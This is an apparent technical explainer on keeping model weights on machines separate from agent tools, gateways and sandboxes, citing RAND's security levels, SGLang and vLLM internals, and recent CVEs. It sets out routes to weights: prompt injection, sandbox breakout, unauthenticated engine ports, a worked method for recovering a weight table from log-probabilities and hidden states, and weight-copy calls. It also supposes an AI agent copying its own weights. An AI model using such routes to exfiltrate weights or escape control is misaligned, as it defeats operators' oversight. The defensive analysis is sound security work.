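# Keeping model weights on separate machines from agent tools, retrieval and user sessions

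## The machines behind an AI agent and the reason to separate them

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in steps and uses other programs to do so. It can search files, run code and open web pages, then use the results to decide its next step. In a chat window this looks like one program, but the company offering the agent runs several kinds, usually on many machines, and only one kind needs the model itself. The company can therefore keep the model on machines that only take in text and generate more, and run the rest elsewhere.

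The main reason to separate these machines is to protect the model from theft. A trained model consists of weights, the numbers learned in training, and whoever copies them can run the model. In a study of how AI companies could protect their weights, the American policy research organization RAND (2024) cited reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief avoids the cost of training but needs hardware to run the copy, and RAND then put the cost of running it below half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). The thief also needs to know the model's architecture, which the structure of the weights may reveal.

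### The parts of an agent service

A weight host is a machine, usually with GPUs (chips built for parallel arithmetic), that holds the weights in memory and computes the model's outputs. It works entirely in tokens, which computers store as integers. All traffic to and from a weight host passes through a gateway. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describes a gateway that routes requests to servers, limits their rate, counts tokens and filters content. The draft places this gateway in the "access zone", the part of a data center that faces outside networks, but notes that a gateway serving agents may sit in the computing zone among the accelerators. Knowing that a service has a gateway is therefore not enough to tell how far the rest of the service is from the weights.

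The harness is the program that runs the agent loop. It calls the model, carries out or forwards whatever the model requests, and returns the results. Code that the model writes runs in a sandbox, an isolated environment with its own files and commands. A retrieval service finds documents relevant to a query, from sources such as a company's files or a live database, and supplies them to the model before it answers. The session log is the stored record of the task. Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces* describes it as a log of "every model call, tool call, and result" in which programs can add entries but cannot change past ones.

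Suppose a programmer types "find the bug in this repository". The harness writes the message to the session log, combines it with standing instructions and a description of the available tools, and sends the text to the gateway. The gateway checks the account, counts the request against its limit and passes it to a weight host. The weight host returns a short piece of structured text naming a tool and a command, such as the one that runs the project's tests. The harness forwards the command to the sandbox, which has a copy of the repository. Two tests fail. The harness logs the error messages, adds them to the conversation and calls the model again. This time the output might be a request to open a file, and after that a query to the retrieval service about a library the file uses. Twenty rounds later, the model outputs a paragraph with no tool request, explaining that a date comparison ignores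 time zones, and the harness shows it to the programmer. In all those rounds, the weight host only received and returned text, and never opened the repository, ran a test or searched for a document.

The model can run on a separate machine from its tools because a tool call, the structured request in the example, is text. The model can therefore ask for an action without its host performing it. Anthropic's developer page *How tool use works* states that "the model never runs anything on its own." OpenAI's *function calling* guide describes the same division of work in five steps. The developer's application sends a request with a list of tools, receives a tool call, executes code on its own side, sends the output back and receives the final reply. For a question about the weather in Paris, the application looks up the temperature and the model uses it to write the reply.

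The model and the harness communicate through text, so they can run on separate machines, but they don't have to. An operator can run the harness and the sandbox on the same machine that has the weights in memory, and someone with one workstation and a downloaded model would naturally do this.

### Three boundaries

Three separate lines run through such a service, and people easily take one for another.

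- **Weight host to gateway.** This line determines whether anything outside can get at the weights. If it holds, other programs can send requests and receive answers, and that is all.
- **Harness to sandbox.** Here the aim is to keep code written by the model away from the harness, its credentials and the records of the session.
- **Harness to outside services.** An agent may act on a user's email, code repositories or calendar. This line concerns who holds the passwords for those services, and whether the agent ever sees them.

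A product can have any one of these separations without the others. Anthropic's *Tool use with Claude* distinguishes client tools, which run in the customer's own application, from server tools such as web search and code execution, which run on Anthropic's infrastructure. A customer who uses the client tool for shell commands runs them on a different machine from the weights. But if that machine also runs the harness, and the customer's passwords are in the same directory, nothing separates the harness from the sandbox. Conversely, a university lab could run an open-weight model and its harness on one server and rent sandboxes from a cloud company. The generated code would be well contained, but any flaw in the harness would still expose the weights.

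According to Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents*, the first version of Managed Agents, the company's hosted service, put the session, the harness and the sandbox in a single container (a lightweight isolated environment for running programs), so the code Claude wrote ran next to credentials. Anthropic later moved the harness out of the container and put the passwords for outside services in a vault that the sandbox cannot reach. Neither change concerned the weights. When a vendor says that its agent "runs in a sandbox", a buyer therefore learns something about the generated code but not where the model is.

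### How a break-in could reach the weights

Machines that run tools do dangerous work. A sandbox runs code that no person has reviewed, and a browser loads pages that anyone may have written. Such a page can carry a prompt injection, which is text that an attacker plants so that the model treats it as an instruction. Guo and Tomlinson consider language models particularly vulnerable to prompt injection because they typically have to handle untrusted input and access control is hard to apply to them.

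RAND describes a real attack on MathGPT, an application that used OpenAI's GPT-3 to turn users' questions into Python code and then ran the code. The attacker worded a question so that GPT-3 produced code of the attacker's choosing, which gained access to the application's environment variables, where programs often keep passwords and keys. GPT-3's weights were on OpenAI's machines, so this break-in could not reach them.

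If the model had been on the same machine, the attacker would have been one step away from it. Guo and Tomlinson describe that step as a breakout, in which a malicious actor escapes from a container or virtual machine and reaches the underlying host or adjacent memory. The GPU adds other risks. In January 2024 researchers disclosed a flaw named LeftoverLocals, which let a malicious process extract private GPU memory from the system it was running on, and RAND points out that this memory might include model weights. A machine that runs both the model and the agent's tools is safe only as long as every layer of isolation on it works, and RAND regards the software stack as less secure than most engineers are used to.

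Separating machines helps less if they share credentials or a network. Attackers often enter through an unimportant system and move on from there. According to RAND, the intruders in the Sands Hotel hack breached a poorly protected test server, extracted a senior systems engineer's credentials and used them to compromise the rest of the network. Target's attackers came in through its heating and ventilation vendor. A sandbox would give an attacker the same kind of foothold if it had a key to the company's internal storage or a network route to the weight host's administration port. RAND's scoring reflects this risk by counting an attack as a success if it directly advances the theft of the weights, even if it does not obtain them.

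The intruder could also be an AI agent. Guo and Tomlinson count autonomous agents as potential insiders, alongside employees and contractors. An agent with a command line and a network path to its own weights has, in principle, the access a dishonest engineer would need to copy them.

If the machines are really separate, an attacker who takes full control of a sandbox still cannot reach the weights from it. This is a large benefit, but it covers only part of the problem. RAND lists 38 ways of attacking weights in nine categories, including bribery, compromised suppliers and physical break-ins, and warns that strength against one category does not make up for weakness in another. Moving the tools to other machines does not stop a bribed engineer or protect a temporary copy of the weights that a researcher forgot to delete.

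### Theft of the weights and theft of use

An attacker can also steal the use of a model without having its weights. Someone with a stolen account key or control of a hijacked agent can send requests through the gateway just as a paying customer does. Anthropic acknowledges that in the single-container version of Managed Agents, an attacker who obtained the credentials could have started new, unrestricted sessions and given them work. Separating the weights does not prevent this, because the gateway is meant to answer requests.

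A company that discovers stolen use of its model can cancel the key, read the logged queries and tighten the limits. None of these measures works against stolen weights, because the thief runs the copy on other hardware with no monitoring or restrictions. RAND's study makes the same distinction, covering the theft, copying or mimicry of weights but not the misuse of legitimate interfaces.

Two attacks, distillation and model extraction, use requests that look legitimate, so no arrangement of machines behind the gateway stops them. In distillation, the attacker collects a large number of answers and trains another model to imitate them. In model extraction, the attacker tries to work out the weights themselves from the answers. Researchers have recovered one component, the embedding matrix, from several OpenAI models through ordinary access. It is unclear how much more could be extracted,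 and the opinions of experts RAND consulted ranged from very easy to obviously infeasible. Guo and Tomlinson recommend logging queries together with the model's responses, which gives the operator a chance of noticing these attacks.

### RAND's security levels

RAND's report also introduced the scale that people in this field use to grade the protection of weights. It has five levels, SL1 to SL5, and each includes the measures of the levels below it. RAND defines the levels by the attackers a system should withstand and then suggests measures for each, drawing on interviews with more than 30 experts. The later SL5 Standard, a design for high-security AI systems, is named after the top level.

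| Level | Attackers | Some of the measures for the weights |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and experienced hackers making untargeted attacks | Encryption, access control, storage within the organization |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic, moderate-effort attempts | Storage only on servers, never on laptops |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Dedicated machines, and interfaces that make copying hard |
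| SL4 | Leading cyber-capable institutions in their standard operations | Physically separate setups, with hardware limits on the rate of output |
| SL5 | The most capable institutions in their few top-priority operations | A completely isolated network, or sealed hardware that cannot output the weights |

RAND says a system at any of the first four security levels "can likely thwart" its attackers, but says only that an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed to thwart" most of its attackers' operations. In 2024, RAND held that nobody could yet reach SL5. Its experts disagreed more about the upper levels than the lower ones. Some thought the SL3 measures were sufficient against everyone, and others thought no system would seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state.

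Starting at SL3, RAND requires that devices storing weights, or the keys protecting them, not "share a machine with less-secure applications or uses". RAND gives the example of machines shared with other organizations, as is common in the cloud, and does not single out agent tools. But the rule seems to cover them, since it is hard to think of a less secure use than running whatever code a stranger's prompt has led a model to write.

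SL4 adds physical separation from the outside world, with a small set of defined and managed connections. RAND allows the protected area to be a single device or a whole data center, but the SL3 rule about shared machines still applies within it, so sandboxes still can't share machines with the weights. RAND repeats this advice in a separate list of security controls, which recommends segmenting the systems that process weights and isolating weight storage from external access and interaction.

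Isolation would be useless if the remaining connections let the weights out, so RAND also wants organizations to harden the interfaces. RAND considers this practical because "most use cases do not require flexible read access to the full weights". For a model serving the public, one interface it suggests at SL3 accepts only text and returns only the output tokens or the logits, the model's scores for each possible next token. For researchers who must run their own code against the weights, one option is to cap the output rate. RAND's example is 400 kilobytes an hour, or about 3.5 gigabytes a year, which is small compared with models of a terabyte or more. Another option is a computer or network with no outside connections, in a room that no storage device may enter or leave.

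RAND adds that an interface can fail the test even if it has no instruction to copy the weights. For example, a harmless-looking function might return the one weight at a given position in the file, but anyone allowed to call it enough times can read out the whole model.

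## What passes between the machine holding the weights and the gateway

RAND suggests a narrow interface that accepts text and returns tokens. The program behind that interface on a weight host, called an inference engine, loads the weights, schedules requests and runs the model. It usually also formats conversations, decodes images and extracts tool calls from the output. Most of this extra work needs only an ordinary processor and no access to the weights, so another machine can do it.

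PyTorch's *SMG*, a blog post by the developers of Shepherd Model Gateway (SMG), describes an open-source program that sits between users and engines such as vLLM and SGLang. It sends the engine prepared tokens and receives generated tokens back over gRPC, a protocol that lets one program call functions in another through compact binary messages. SGLang documents an open-source gateway with the same design, the SGLang Model Gateway. The two gateways are closely related (the command `smg launch` also starts SGLang's), so they are better evidence that the design works than that two teams arrived at it independently.

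### One model call, step by step

Suppose a product lets its model search the web, and a user uploads a screenshot of an error message and asks what it means. The request goes through nine steps, and only one uses the weights.

| Step | What it works on | Needs the weights? | Where SMG runs it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat template | Messages and tool descriptions | No | Gateway |
| Tokenization | Text and a vocabulary file | No | Gateway |
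| Image preprocessing | Image files | No | Gateway by default |
| The model's computation | Tokens and image data | Yes | Engine |
| Sampling | Scores for the next token | No | Engine |
| Stop detection | Generated tokens or text | No | Gateway or engine |
| Conversion back to text | Generated tokens | No | Gateway |
| Separation of reasoning from answer | Generated text | No | Gateway |
| Extraction of tool calls | Generated text | No | Gateway |

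The request arrives as a list of messages, each labeled as coming from the system, the user or a tool. A language model takes in one continuous sequence, so a chat template, a short script that developers publish with the model, joins the messages with special markers between speakers and adds descriptions of the available tools. A tokenizer then splits the text into pieces from a fixed vocabulary and replaces each piece with its number. The vocabulary is separate from the weights, and SGLang's gateway (SMG) can load it from a local directory or from the model-sharing site Hugging Face. Agents resend the conversation on every call with a little added at the end, so SMG caches the tokenizations of whole prompts and of shared beginnings.

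SMG prepares the screenshot separately, by downloading the file, decoding it, resizing it and converting it to arrays of pixel values in the form the model expects. To do this, its developers rewrote large parts of Hugging Face's image-processing code from Python into Rust, a faster language. A rewrite can change the result slightly. Su and Lin (2026) warn in *smg-grpc-servicer 0.16.0*, the manual for the part of SMG that runs beside the engine, that without one particular JPEG library SMG falls back on another decoder, which can give slightly different values for up to 20% of the data in a decoded picture. A company that moves this step should therefore check that the model still receives the same picture.

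The engine first uses the weights to process the whole prompt, a phase called prefill, and then to generate the answer one token at a time, a phase called decode. Each pass through the model produces a list of scores, one for every entry in the vocabulary. Sampling picks one token, either the highest-scoring one or a random one, with higher-scoring tokens more likely. The choice is simple arithmetic, but the model cannot continue without the chosen token because it is the input to the next pass.

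Generation ends when the model produces a special end token, reaches a length limit or writes a stop phrase set by the caller. The first two are easy to check from the token numbers. A stop phrase may span several tokens, so the program looking for it must first turn them back into text. PyTorch lists stop detection among the tasks that SMG moves to the gateway, but according to Su and Lin, SGLang's engine still matches stop phrases itself, as does NVIDIA's TensorRT-LLM. Matching in the engine lets generation stop sooner, because when a distant gateway finds the phrase, the engine keeps generating unwanted tokens until the order to stop arrives.

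When output comes back, the gateway looks up the text for each token number and holds back incomplete characters, since a single emoji can take several tokens. Many models write out their reasoning between two markers before they answer, and a parser uses the markers to separate the reasoning from the answer. The markers differ between model families, so SGLang has separate parsers for DeepSeek-R1, Qwen 3, Kimi K2 and others. Another parser looks for tool calls, which some models write as JSON and others as XML or as a Python function call. In the example, it finds a web search for the text of the error message. The gateway can run the search itself or pass the request to a harness elsewhere.

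### Chat history, tools and similar systems

SMG runs such searches itself. It connects to tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way for AI applications to call outside programs, and can run several tool calls at once or wait for a person's approval. It also stores the chat history in a database such as PostgreSQL or Redis, so the engine keeps no record of conversations between requests. SGLang's gateway does the same, so in both systems one program acts as the gateway and handles a large part of the harness's work.

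This keeps tools away from the weights but can put them on the same machine as the gateway. SGLang's gateway, for example, can connect to an MCP tool by starting it as a local process. An attacker who takes over that tool is then on the same machine as the only program with permission to call the weight host. Running the tools on other machines and connecting over the network avoids this.

Other projects are working toward the same split. vLLM's *Renderer APIs* let a machine without a GPU apply the template, tokenize the text and process images. The stated aim is to make the engine "a pure token-in / token-out service". vLLM's *Derenderer APIs* handle the return path, using vLLM's own parsers so that the answer has the same form as one from an ordinary vLLM server. NVIDIA's serving framework, Dynamo, has a counterpart that NVIDIA marks as experimental. NVIDIA's *vLLM Sidecar* describes it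 as a worker that needs only a CPU and connects to vLLM's gRPC service. A sidecar is ordinarily a helper program that runs beside the main one, so using it does not by itself put the weights on a separate machine.

As of spring 2026 the split was still unusual. Speakers from llm-d, an open-source project for running models across many machines, told the PyTorch Conference (2026) in April that tokenization was still built into the engines. They had tried three ways to separate it, each with gaps, and were settling on vLLM's renderer while helping to define a shared token interface. They wanted the gateway to have the tokens so that it could send a request to the weight host that already has the matching KV cache, the stored intermediate values for text it has already processed. In a test by SMG's developers with eight copies of a Llama model, this kind of routing cut the average wait for the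 first token by 23%.

### What the speed measurements compare

SMG also began as an attempt to save GPU time. Its developers found that tokenization, which converts text to numbers, slowed both vLLM and SGLang under heavy traffic. The tokenizers are fast compiled code, but the engines call them through Python, whose global interpreter lock lets only one thread execute Python code at a time. With enough requests, GPUs sat idle waiting for tokenized input.

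The developers tested the new design by running eight models on NVIDIA H100 GPUs, using both vLLM and SGLang, with 1 to 256 concurrent requests. Each of the 1,082 pairs of measurements compares the gRPC connection with an older method, an HTTP connection that sends requests as JSON text. PyTorch gives no figures for running the engine without a gateway.

With one request at a time, there was no clear difference between gRPC and HTTP. At 256 concurrent requests, gRPC gave about 8% more throughput. The gain was larger with long prompts, averaging 12.2% across all models at 7,800 input tokens. A compressed version of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 gained the most, producing up to 1,150 output tokens per second over gRPC at that length and 327 over HTTP, a factor of 3.5.

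That last figure is a poor guide for other operators. PyTorch attributes it to the overhead of encoding long prompts as JSON, but that overhead seems too small to explain it. The scenario's label suggests 200 output tokens per request, so 1,150 tokens per second would be fewer than six requests per second. The prompts for those requests total about 45,000 tokens, or roughly 200 kilobytes of text, and one processor core can encode far more JSON than that each second. Tokenization in Python or a fault specific to the HTTP setup may have contributed, but the benchmark does not separate these causes. The averages, which come from the product's developers, are more believable.

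Sending tokens over gRPC was at least as fast as using the older connection, a modest but useful result for someone who wants to protect weights. The post does not say whether the gateway and the GPUs were on separate machines during the tests, so the delay a real network between them would add remains unknown.

### What has to stay with the weights

It makes sense to sample on the weight host and send out only the result. The gateway could in principle do the sampling, but the engine would then have to send it the whole list of scores for every token. With a vocabulary of 128,000 entries and two bytes per score, that is 256 kilobytes per token, compared with at most four bytes for the token number. At 1,150 tokens per second, the scores would take up almost 300 megabytes per second. RAND's example of a cap for researchers, 400 kilobytes an hour, would be reached during the second token.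 An attacker could also learn much more about the model from the full scores than from the chosen words.

Constrained decoding is harder to place. A developer who wants the model to return, say, a valid JSON record can send a grammar along with the request, meaning a formal description of the permitted output. The engine compiles the grammar into a checker that keeps track of what the model has written so far. Before each choice, the checker works out the set *A* of tokens that could legally come next. Tokens outside *A* get a probability of zero, and a token *i* inside it, with score *zᵢ*, gets

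*pᵢ* = exp(*zᵢ*) / Σ exp(*zⱼ*), with the sum over all tokens *j* in *A*.

After an opening brace, for instance, *A* might contain only quotation marks and spaces. Once the sampler picks one, the checker moves on and *A* changes. At one bit per vocabulary entry, *A* takes 16 kilobytes, which is small enough to send. But because it depends on the token just chosen, computing it at the gateway would delay every token by a round trip between the two machines.

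In SMG, the gateway therefore writes the grammar, for example from the description of a tool that the model must call, and the engine enforces it. As a result, some other steps have to return to the weight host. Su and Lin explain that SGLang's engine keeps its own tokenizer, even though SMG has already tokenized the prompt, because the engine's grammar software needs one. If the model reasons before it answers, the grammar must not apply until the reasoning is over, so the engine may also need a parser to detect when it ends.

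The grammar is a security concern because part of it may come straight from a customer's request, and a grammar compiler is a complicated program to expose to untrusted input. SMG's component beside the engine rejects some grammars early, such as a JSON schema that requires a number to be a multiple of another when the engine's software can't enforce that. Su and Lin present this as a compatibility check, which stops the engine from silently ignoring a rule. Nothing suggests that it would catch a grammar written to crash or exploit the compiler.

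Images raise a similar problem because a language model can't process pixel values directly. An image encoder first turns them into vectors that take the place of tokens in the sequence. The encoder is a neural network with its own weights, so if an operator moves it to another machine, that machine is also a weight host. SMG supports separate machines for encoding, prefill and decode, and can spread the images in one request over several encoders. According to NVIDIA's *SGLang Multimodal*, an encoder worker in Dynamo sends its vectors directly to the worker that runs the language model. Each of these connections is another path into a weight host, and each carries data other than tokens.

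SMG's gateway downloads pictures by default, but an operator can have a vLLM worker accept web addresses and download the files itself. SGLang's engine also does this in Dynamo's simplest setup. The weight host then needs a route to the internet and opens addresses that a user has chosen. Su and Lin say that unless the operator sets a list of permitted sites, the worker will download from any public address the gateway forwards. The worker refuses private addresses, even after a redirect, and NVIDIA's *Multimodal Model Serving* describes a similar rule for Dynamo. Such rules stop a user from using the engine to reach a company's internal systems, but an attacker who already controls the engine could still send weights out over the same internet connection. Leaving downloads to the gateway removes the need for that connection.

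Customers' adapters stay on the weight host because they are also weights. The common kind, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), changes a model's behaviour by adding a small correction to some of its large tables of numbers. Where the original model multiplies its input *x* by a table *W*, the adapted one computes *Wx* + *B*(*Ax*), where *A* and *B* are much thinner tables. If *W* has 4,096 rows and columns and the thin tables have a width of 16, the adapter adds about 131,000 numbers to nearly 17 million. Because the adapters are so small, one weight host can serve many customers from a single copy of the base model, as long as it has all their adapters available.

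SMG's gateway sends only an identifier for the adapter with each request, so the adapter file has to reach the engine separately. Su and Lin note that the gRPC call for loading an adapter is not implemented for SGLang, which means the operator must use some other channel. If customers train their adapters elsewhere and upload them, that channel carries outsiders' files to the machine with the most valuable data, and a gateway that handles only tokens never inspects them.

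### Whether the faster gateway is also a safer one

Exchanging only tokens with the outside does not ensure that an engine protects its weights well. The software does not even guarantee that the engine and the gateway run on different machines, so an operator who wants that separation has to set it up. SGLang describes a mode that launches the gateway and its engines together in one process, and SMG has one that connects to an engine on the same host through local sockets.

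The next weakness is that the engine often cannot identify its callers. In its source code, vLLM's Python gRPC server opens an "insecure" port, which has no encryption and requires no proof of the caller's identity. By default, the server listens on all of the machine's network connections. It also lists its available calls for any client. Su and Lin's package now replaces this server with one written in Rust, but their manual, which covers timeouts and memory in detail, mentions no login for the new server's port. SMG's gateway code accepts both encrypted and unencrypted addresses and presents no certificate of its own, so even an engine that checked certificates could not use one to identify the gateway.

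SGLang's gateway also requires no authentication by default, a setting its documentation recommends only for trusted environments. The gateway can connect to the engines over mutual TLS, in which both sides prove their identity with certificates, but the documentation describes this for HTTP mode. The gRPC mode, which has the cleaner interface because it moves tokenization and parsing to the gateway, therefore has less documented protection. NVIDIA similarly says that Dynamo's internal connections must run inside a trusted network and never be reachable by untrusted clients.

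All of these projects rely largely on the network to keep unauthorized users out. That is reasonable for a throughput tool inside a well-guarded cluster, but it is a poor defense against the attack that the separation is supposed to survive, in which someone breaks into a sandbox or a retrieval server on the same internal network. If that machine can reach the engine's port, the intruder can use the model without an account or a rate limit, and the gateway's logs will not record it.

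Whether the intruder could get further depends on what else the port offers. An earlier version of vLLM's gRPC service had six calls: generate text, compute embeddings, cancel a request, check health, report on the model, and report on the server. The list has since grown, and SMG's shared client code can also clear the KV cache, start and stop a performance profiler, follow changes in the cache, and download the tokenizer. None of these calls reads or replaces weights, which is a point in the design's favour, but a hostile caller could still use them to slow the service down or learn something about other users' traffic.

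The engines' older HTTP servers can be more dangerous than their gRPC servers. SGLang's HTTP server has a call that loads new weights from disk, but the call works only if the operator has set a separate administrator key and the caller presents it. So blocking the HTTP port is as important as guarding the gRPC port.

The checks on messages are meant mainly to prevent accidents. vLLM rejects requests that contain negative token numbers. The SMG component that runs beside a vLLM engine caps each image sent inside a request at 32 MiB by default and limits how many it processes at once, but vLLM's Python server sets no limit on message size. Token lists are easy to check properly because every entry must be a whole number between zero and the size of the vocabulary. The same connection also carries grammars, pixel arrays and web addresses, which are much harder to check.

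Requests can also carry code. Su and Lin mention that requests to SGLang may include custom logit processors, small programs that adjust the scores before sampling. If callers can supply their own processor, rather than only choose one the operator has installed, their code runs in the process that has the weights in memory, and keeping the weights on a separate machine does not protect against that.

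The answers deserve as much attention as the requests. SMG can return log-probabilities, which are the scores in a normalized form, and for SGLang also hidden states, the vectors that the model's last layer produces for each token. Together these can give away actual weights. In most models the scores are *z* = *Uh*, where *h* is the hidden state and *U* is a table of weights with one row for each vocabulary entry. Subtracting one log-probability from another gives

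log *pᵢ* − log *pⱼ* = (*uᵢ* − *uⱼ*) · *h*,

which is a linear equation in the unknown rows *uᵢ* and *uⱼ*. If *h* has 8,192 components, then 8,192 independent hidden states with their log-probabilities are enough to solve for the difference between the two rows, and repeating this for the other tokens recovers the whole table apart from one common row. Rounding adds some error, and an engine that returns only the highest-ranked tokens makes the job slower. The table is also just one layer and cannot run on its own. But this is a much easier route to it than the extraction attacks on OpenAI's models, which had to work without hidden states. SGLang lets the operator restrict which hidden states the engine returns, and a service for the public has little reason to return any.

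The gateway also has administrative calls. In SGLang, these let a caller register a new engine or upload a WebAssembly module, a small sandboxed program that can read and change requests. An attacker who reached these calls could register their own machine as an engine and receive a share of users' conversations, though the weights would stay safe.

An operator could close most of these gaps with a small filter in front of the engine that accepts calls only from the gateway. The filter would allow only text generation, cancellation and health checks, accept token numbers and a few bounded settings, and return only tokens. Plain conversations and most tool use would still work. Images would need a second, equally strict path for pixel data. Losing guaranteed JSON output would be a problem, because developers rely on it to make tool calls dependable. The operator could keep it by having the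 gateway write every grammar, but the gateway would still base those grammars on tool descriptions that customers supply.

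## Serving software that adds other work to the machine holding the weights

A filter that admits only token requests gives little protection to a weight host if the engine behind it has other connections. vLLM and SGLang can also run an agent's tools, download pictures, execute Python code that comes with a model, and send their weights to another server. Operators turn these features on for reasons such as a faster restart or one less program to manage. But each one gives the weight host work unrelated to computing tokens, and several have led to serious security flaws.

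### Tools inside the engine

OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models have built-in support for a web browser and a Python interpreter, and vLLM added an agent loop to its server so that the models could use them. Starting the server with `--tool-server demo` enables both tools. According to vLLM's guide to these models, a request to the newer Responses interface can then trigger tool use in the middle of the model's reasoning. The chat interface on the same server never runs a tool and leaves tool calls to the client. Whether the machine holding the weights also acts as the agent harness can therefore depend on which interface a client calls.

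SGLang's *GPT OSS* describes the same option with the same two tools. Neither engine enables it by default.

In both engines the Python tool normally runs code in a Docker container, which provides only light isolation because it shares the host's operating-system kernel. vLLM's *Security* states that this container has no network isolation by default. Code inside it may reach the host's network, other machines nearby and the cloud provider's metadata service, from which programs on a rented machine can often obtain credentials. The MathGPT attacker got generated code to run on a machine that had no weights. On a vLLM server with the demo interpreter, the same attack would run code on the machine that holds the weights, with only the container separating the two.

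One setting, called `dangerously_use_uv` in vLLM and `UV` in SGLang, removes even the container. Generated code then runs directly on the host, next to the weights, with whatever permissions the tool process has. Although vLLM's name for the setting marks it as dangerous, vLLM's setup recipe *gpt-oss-120b* lists it beside Docker as one of two ways to get the Python tool working.

Both projects treat these tools as demonstrations and suggest connecting the engine to separate MCP servers in production. Generated code then runs on another machine, but the agent loop stays in the engine. The weight host still opens connections to the tool servers, copies their tool descriptions into the prompt and processes results that may come from a hostile web page. Running the loop on another machine removes all of this work from the weight host.

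Tool calls can create a security risk even if no tool runs. In August 2025, vLLM published an advisory about a remote code execution flaw in its parser for Qwen3-Coder tool calls. Such a parser reads the model's output, which a user's prompt or a web page can influence. SMG parses tool calls at the gateway, where the same flaw would have exposed a machine without weights.

### Pictures from users

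vLLM's developers have had trouble making picture downloads from user-supplied addresses safe. In October 2025 they disclosed that a user could make the server send requests to internal systems. OSV's *GHSA-3f6c-7fw2-ppm4*, an entry in a database of flaws in open-source software, lists databases, internal interfaces and other model servers among the possible targets. The remedy was a list of permitted sites, which the operator has to fill in.

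In January 2026, *CVE-2026-24779*, an entry in MITRE's catalog of known software flaws, described another way to make the server contact internal systems. vLLM 0.14.1 patched this, but the patched code checked an address with one library and fetched it with another, and the two could parse the same address differently. Nixpkgs Security Tracker's *NIXPKGS-2026-0597* lists 0.17.0 as the version that fixed the mismatch.

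In August 2026, OSV's *CVE-2026-73560* (2026) reported that the image and audio loader for one model, MiMo-V2-Omni, skipped the protections. Before version 0.26.0, the loader would fetch any address and read any local file the vLLM process could access. Those files normally include the weights, but a loader that expects images or audio is unlikely to be useful for copying them.

According to OSV's October 2025 entry, operators also cannot easily leave the filtering to the system that manages the engines, because that system has trouble distinguishing an engine's own requests from those caused by a malicious user. This difficulty matters only while the engine has legitimate reasons to connect to other systems. If the gateway does the downloading, a firewall can block nearly all outgoing connections from the weight host without determining what caused each one.

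Decoding pictures on the machine that holds the weights is risky even if another machine downloads them. *CVE-2026-22778*, an entry in the US government's National Vulnerability Database, describes a flaw in vLLM from version 0.8.3 until 0.14.1. An invalid picture produced an error message that revealed a memory address, and an attacker could combine this with a bug in a JPEG 2000 decoder to run code on the server.

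A more recent example comes from vuln.today's *Vllm*, a page of vulnerability records. Before version 0.32.0, an uploaded picture's contents could determine which decoder vLLM used, regardless of the declared file type. One decoder passes files to Ghostscript, a separate program, which could lead to command execution if the host had a vulnerable copy of Ghostscript. The reported test covered the loader but not a complete request over the network, so the practical risk is less certain than for the JPEG 2000 flaw.

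SMG decodes pictures at the gateway by default, so the damage from such flaws would occur there instead of on the weight host. That protects the weights, but every user's traffic passes through the gateway, which also has permission to call the weight host. A cautious operator could decode pictures on a third machine and pass only checked arrays of pixel values to the gateway.

### Python code in requests and model files

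SGLang can accept custom logit processors with a request, and it runs them in the same process as the weights. NVIDIA's *Logits Processing* explains that SGLang accepts the processor as a serialized Python class (a program object packed into bytes) if the operator has turned the feature on. The feature is off by default in SGLang's printed server settings.

Unpacking serialized data can also be dangerous when nobody meant it to contain code. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2018* (2026) describes unsafe unpacking in vLLM that could crash the server and potentially let an attacker run code in it. The flaw was in the model server itself and involved no tools. vLLM's developers have since fixed it.

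Most custom processing can run on machines other than the weight host. For example, a company can remove names from prompts before tokenization, or check an answer after it is converted back to text. Only code that changes the token scores has to run beside the model. The operator can install a few reviewed processors for this and let callers choose among them by name.

Model files are another way for outside code to arrive. A repository on Hugging Face may contain Python files as well as weights, because new architectures sometimes need code that the engine lacks. Engines have a setting, `trust_remote_code`, that controls whether to run these files. vLLM's developers have found several cases in which the engine ran them even though the operator had not given permission:

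- OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2015* (2026) describes a model configuration that could direct the loader to a second repository and run code from there.
- From version 0.10.1 until 0.14.0, vLLM loaded some Python modules at startup without checking the setting, according to the Nixpkgs Security Tracker.
- Two of vLLM's own model files had the permission written into them as "true". NVD's *CVE-2026-27893* says version 0.18.0 corrected this, and what seems to be the same flaw appears in Red Hat's *CVE-2026-4944*, which names the NemotronVL and KimiK25 models.
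- NVD's *CVE-2026-41523* (2026) concerns a safety check that vLLM had written as an `assert` statement. Python drops such statements in its optimized mode, so the check vanished there until version 0.22.0 replaced it.

The startup flaw is the clearest example of a problem a gateway cannot prevent, because the code runs while the model loads, before the server has received any requests. An attacker needs no access to the service. The risk depends on where the files come from. A laboratory that serves only models it trained itself has little exposure unless someone inside can alter the files. A company that tries out strangers' models on the machines that serve its private ones is much more exposed, and should test them on a machine that holds no valuable weights and has no access to the storage that does.

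### Calls that replace or copy the weights

Engines also accept administrative commands, which the key for ordinary requests may not protect. vLLM's API key covers only URL paths that begin with `/v1`. Other paths on the same server generate text without a key, and one pauses the server for everybody. In a development mode that the vLLM project says operators should never enable in production, another call can run arbitrary methods on the engine. The project therefore recommends placing a reverse proxy in front of the server to forward only requests on an approved list. A similar filter would close most of the gaps in the gRPC interface.

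Some administrative calls change the model. SGLang's call for loading weights from disk is meant for training, where engines must repeatedly load the latest version of a model. SGLang's documentation from August 2025 shows this call succeeding on a server without a key, so the administrator key that SGLang now requires seems to have been added later. SGLang's *RL Admin Control*, which covers the related server SGLang-Omni, says its administrative calls still need no authentication unless the operator sets a key. NVIDIA's *Reference Guide* lists weight updates among the routes that Dynamo exposes on SGLang workers.

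An intruder who can replace the weights could sabotage the service, leaving it running with a model they chose. That access doesn't by itself give them a copy of the original weights.

SGLang can also send weights out, which is a greater concern. Loading a large model from disk takes minutes, so SGLang's developers built R-Fork, announced by LMSYS (2025) on the blog that covers the project. With R-Fork a new server copies the weights from the GPU memory of one that is already running. SGLang offers two methods:

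1. A pull request on GitHub, the site where the developers share code, added calls that connect two servers and start the transfer from one to the other.
2. Another pull request on GitHub added a call that returns the memory addresses and access keys with which a second machine can read the weights directly.

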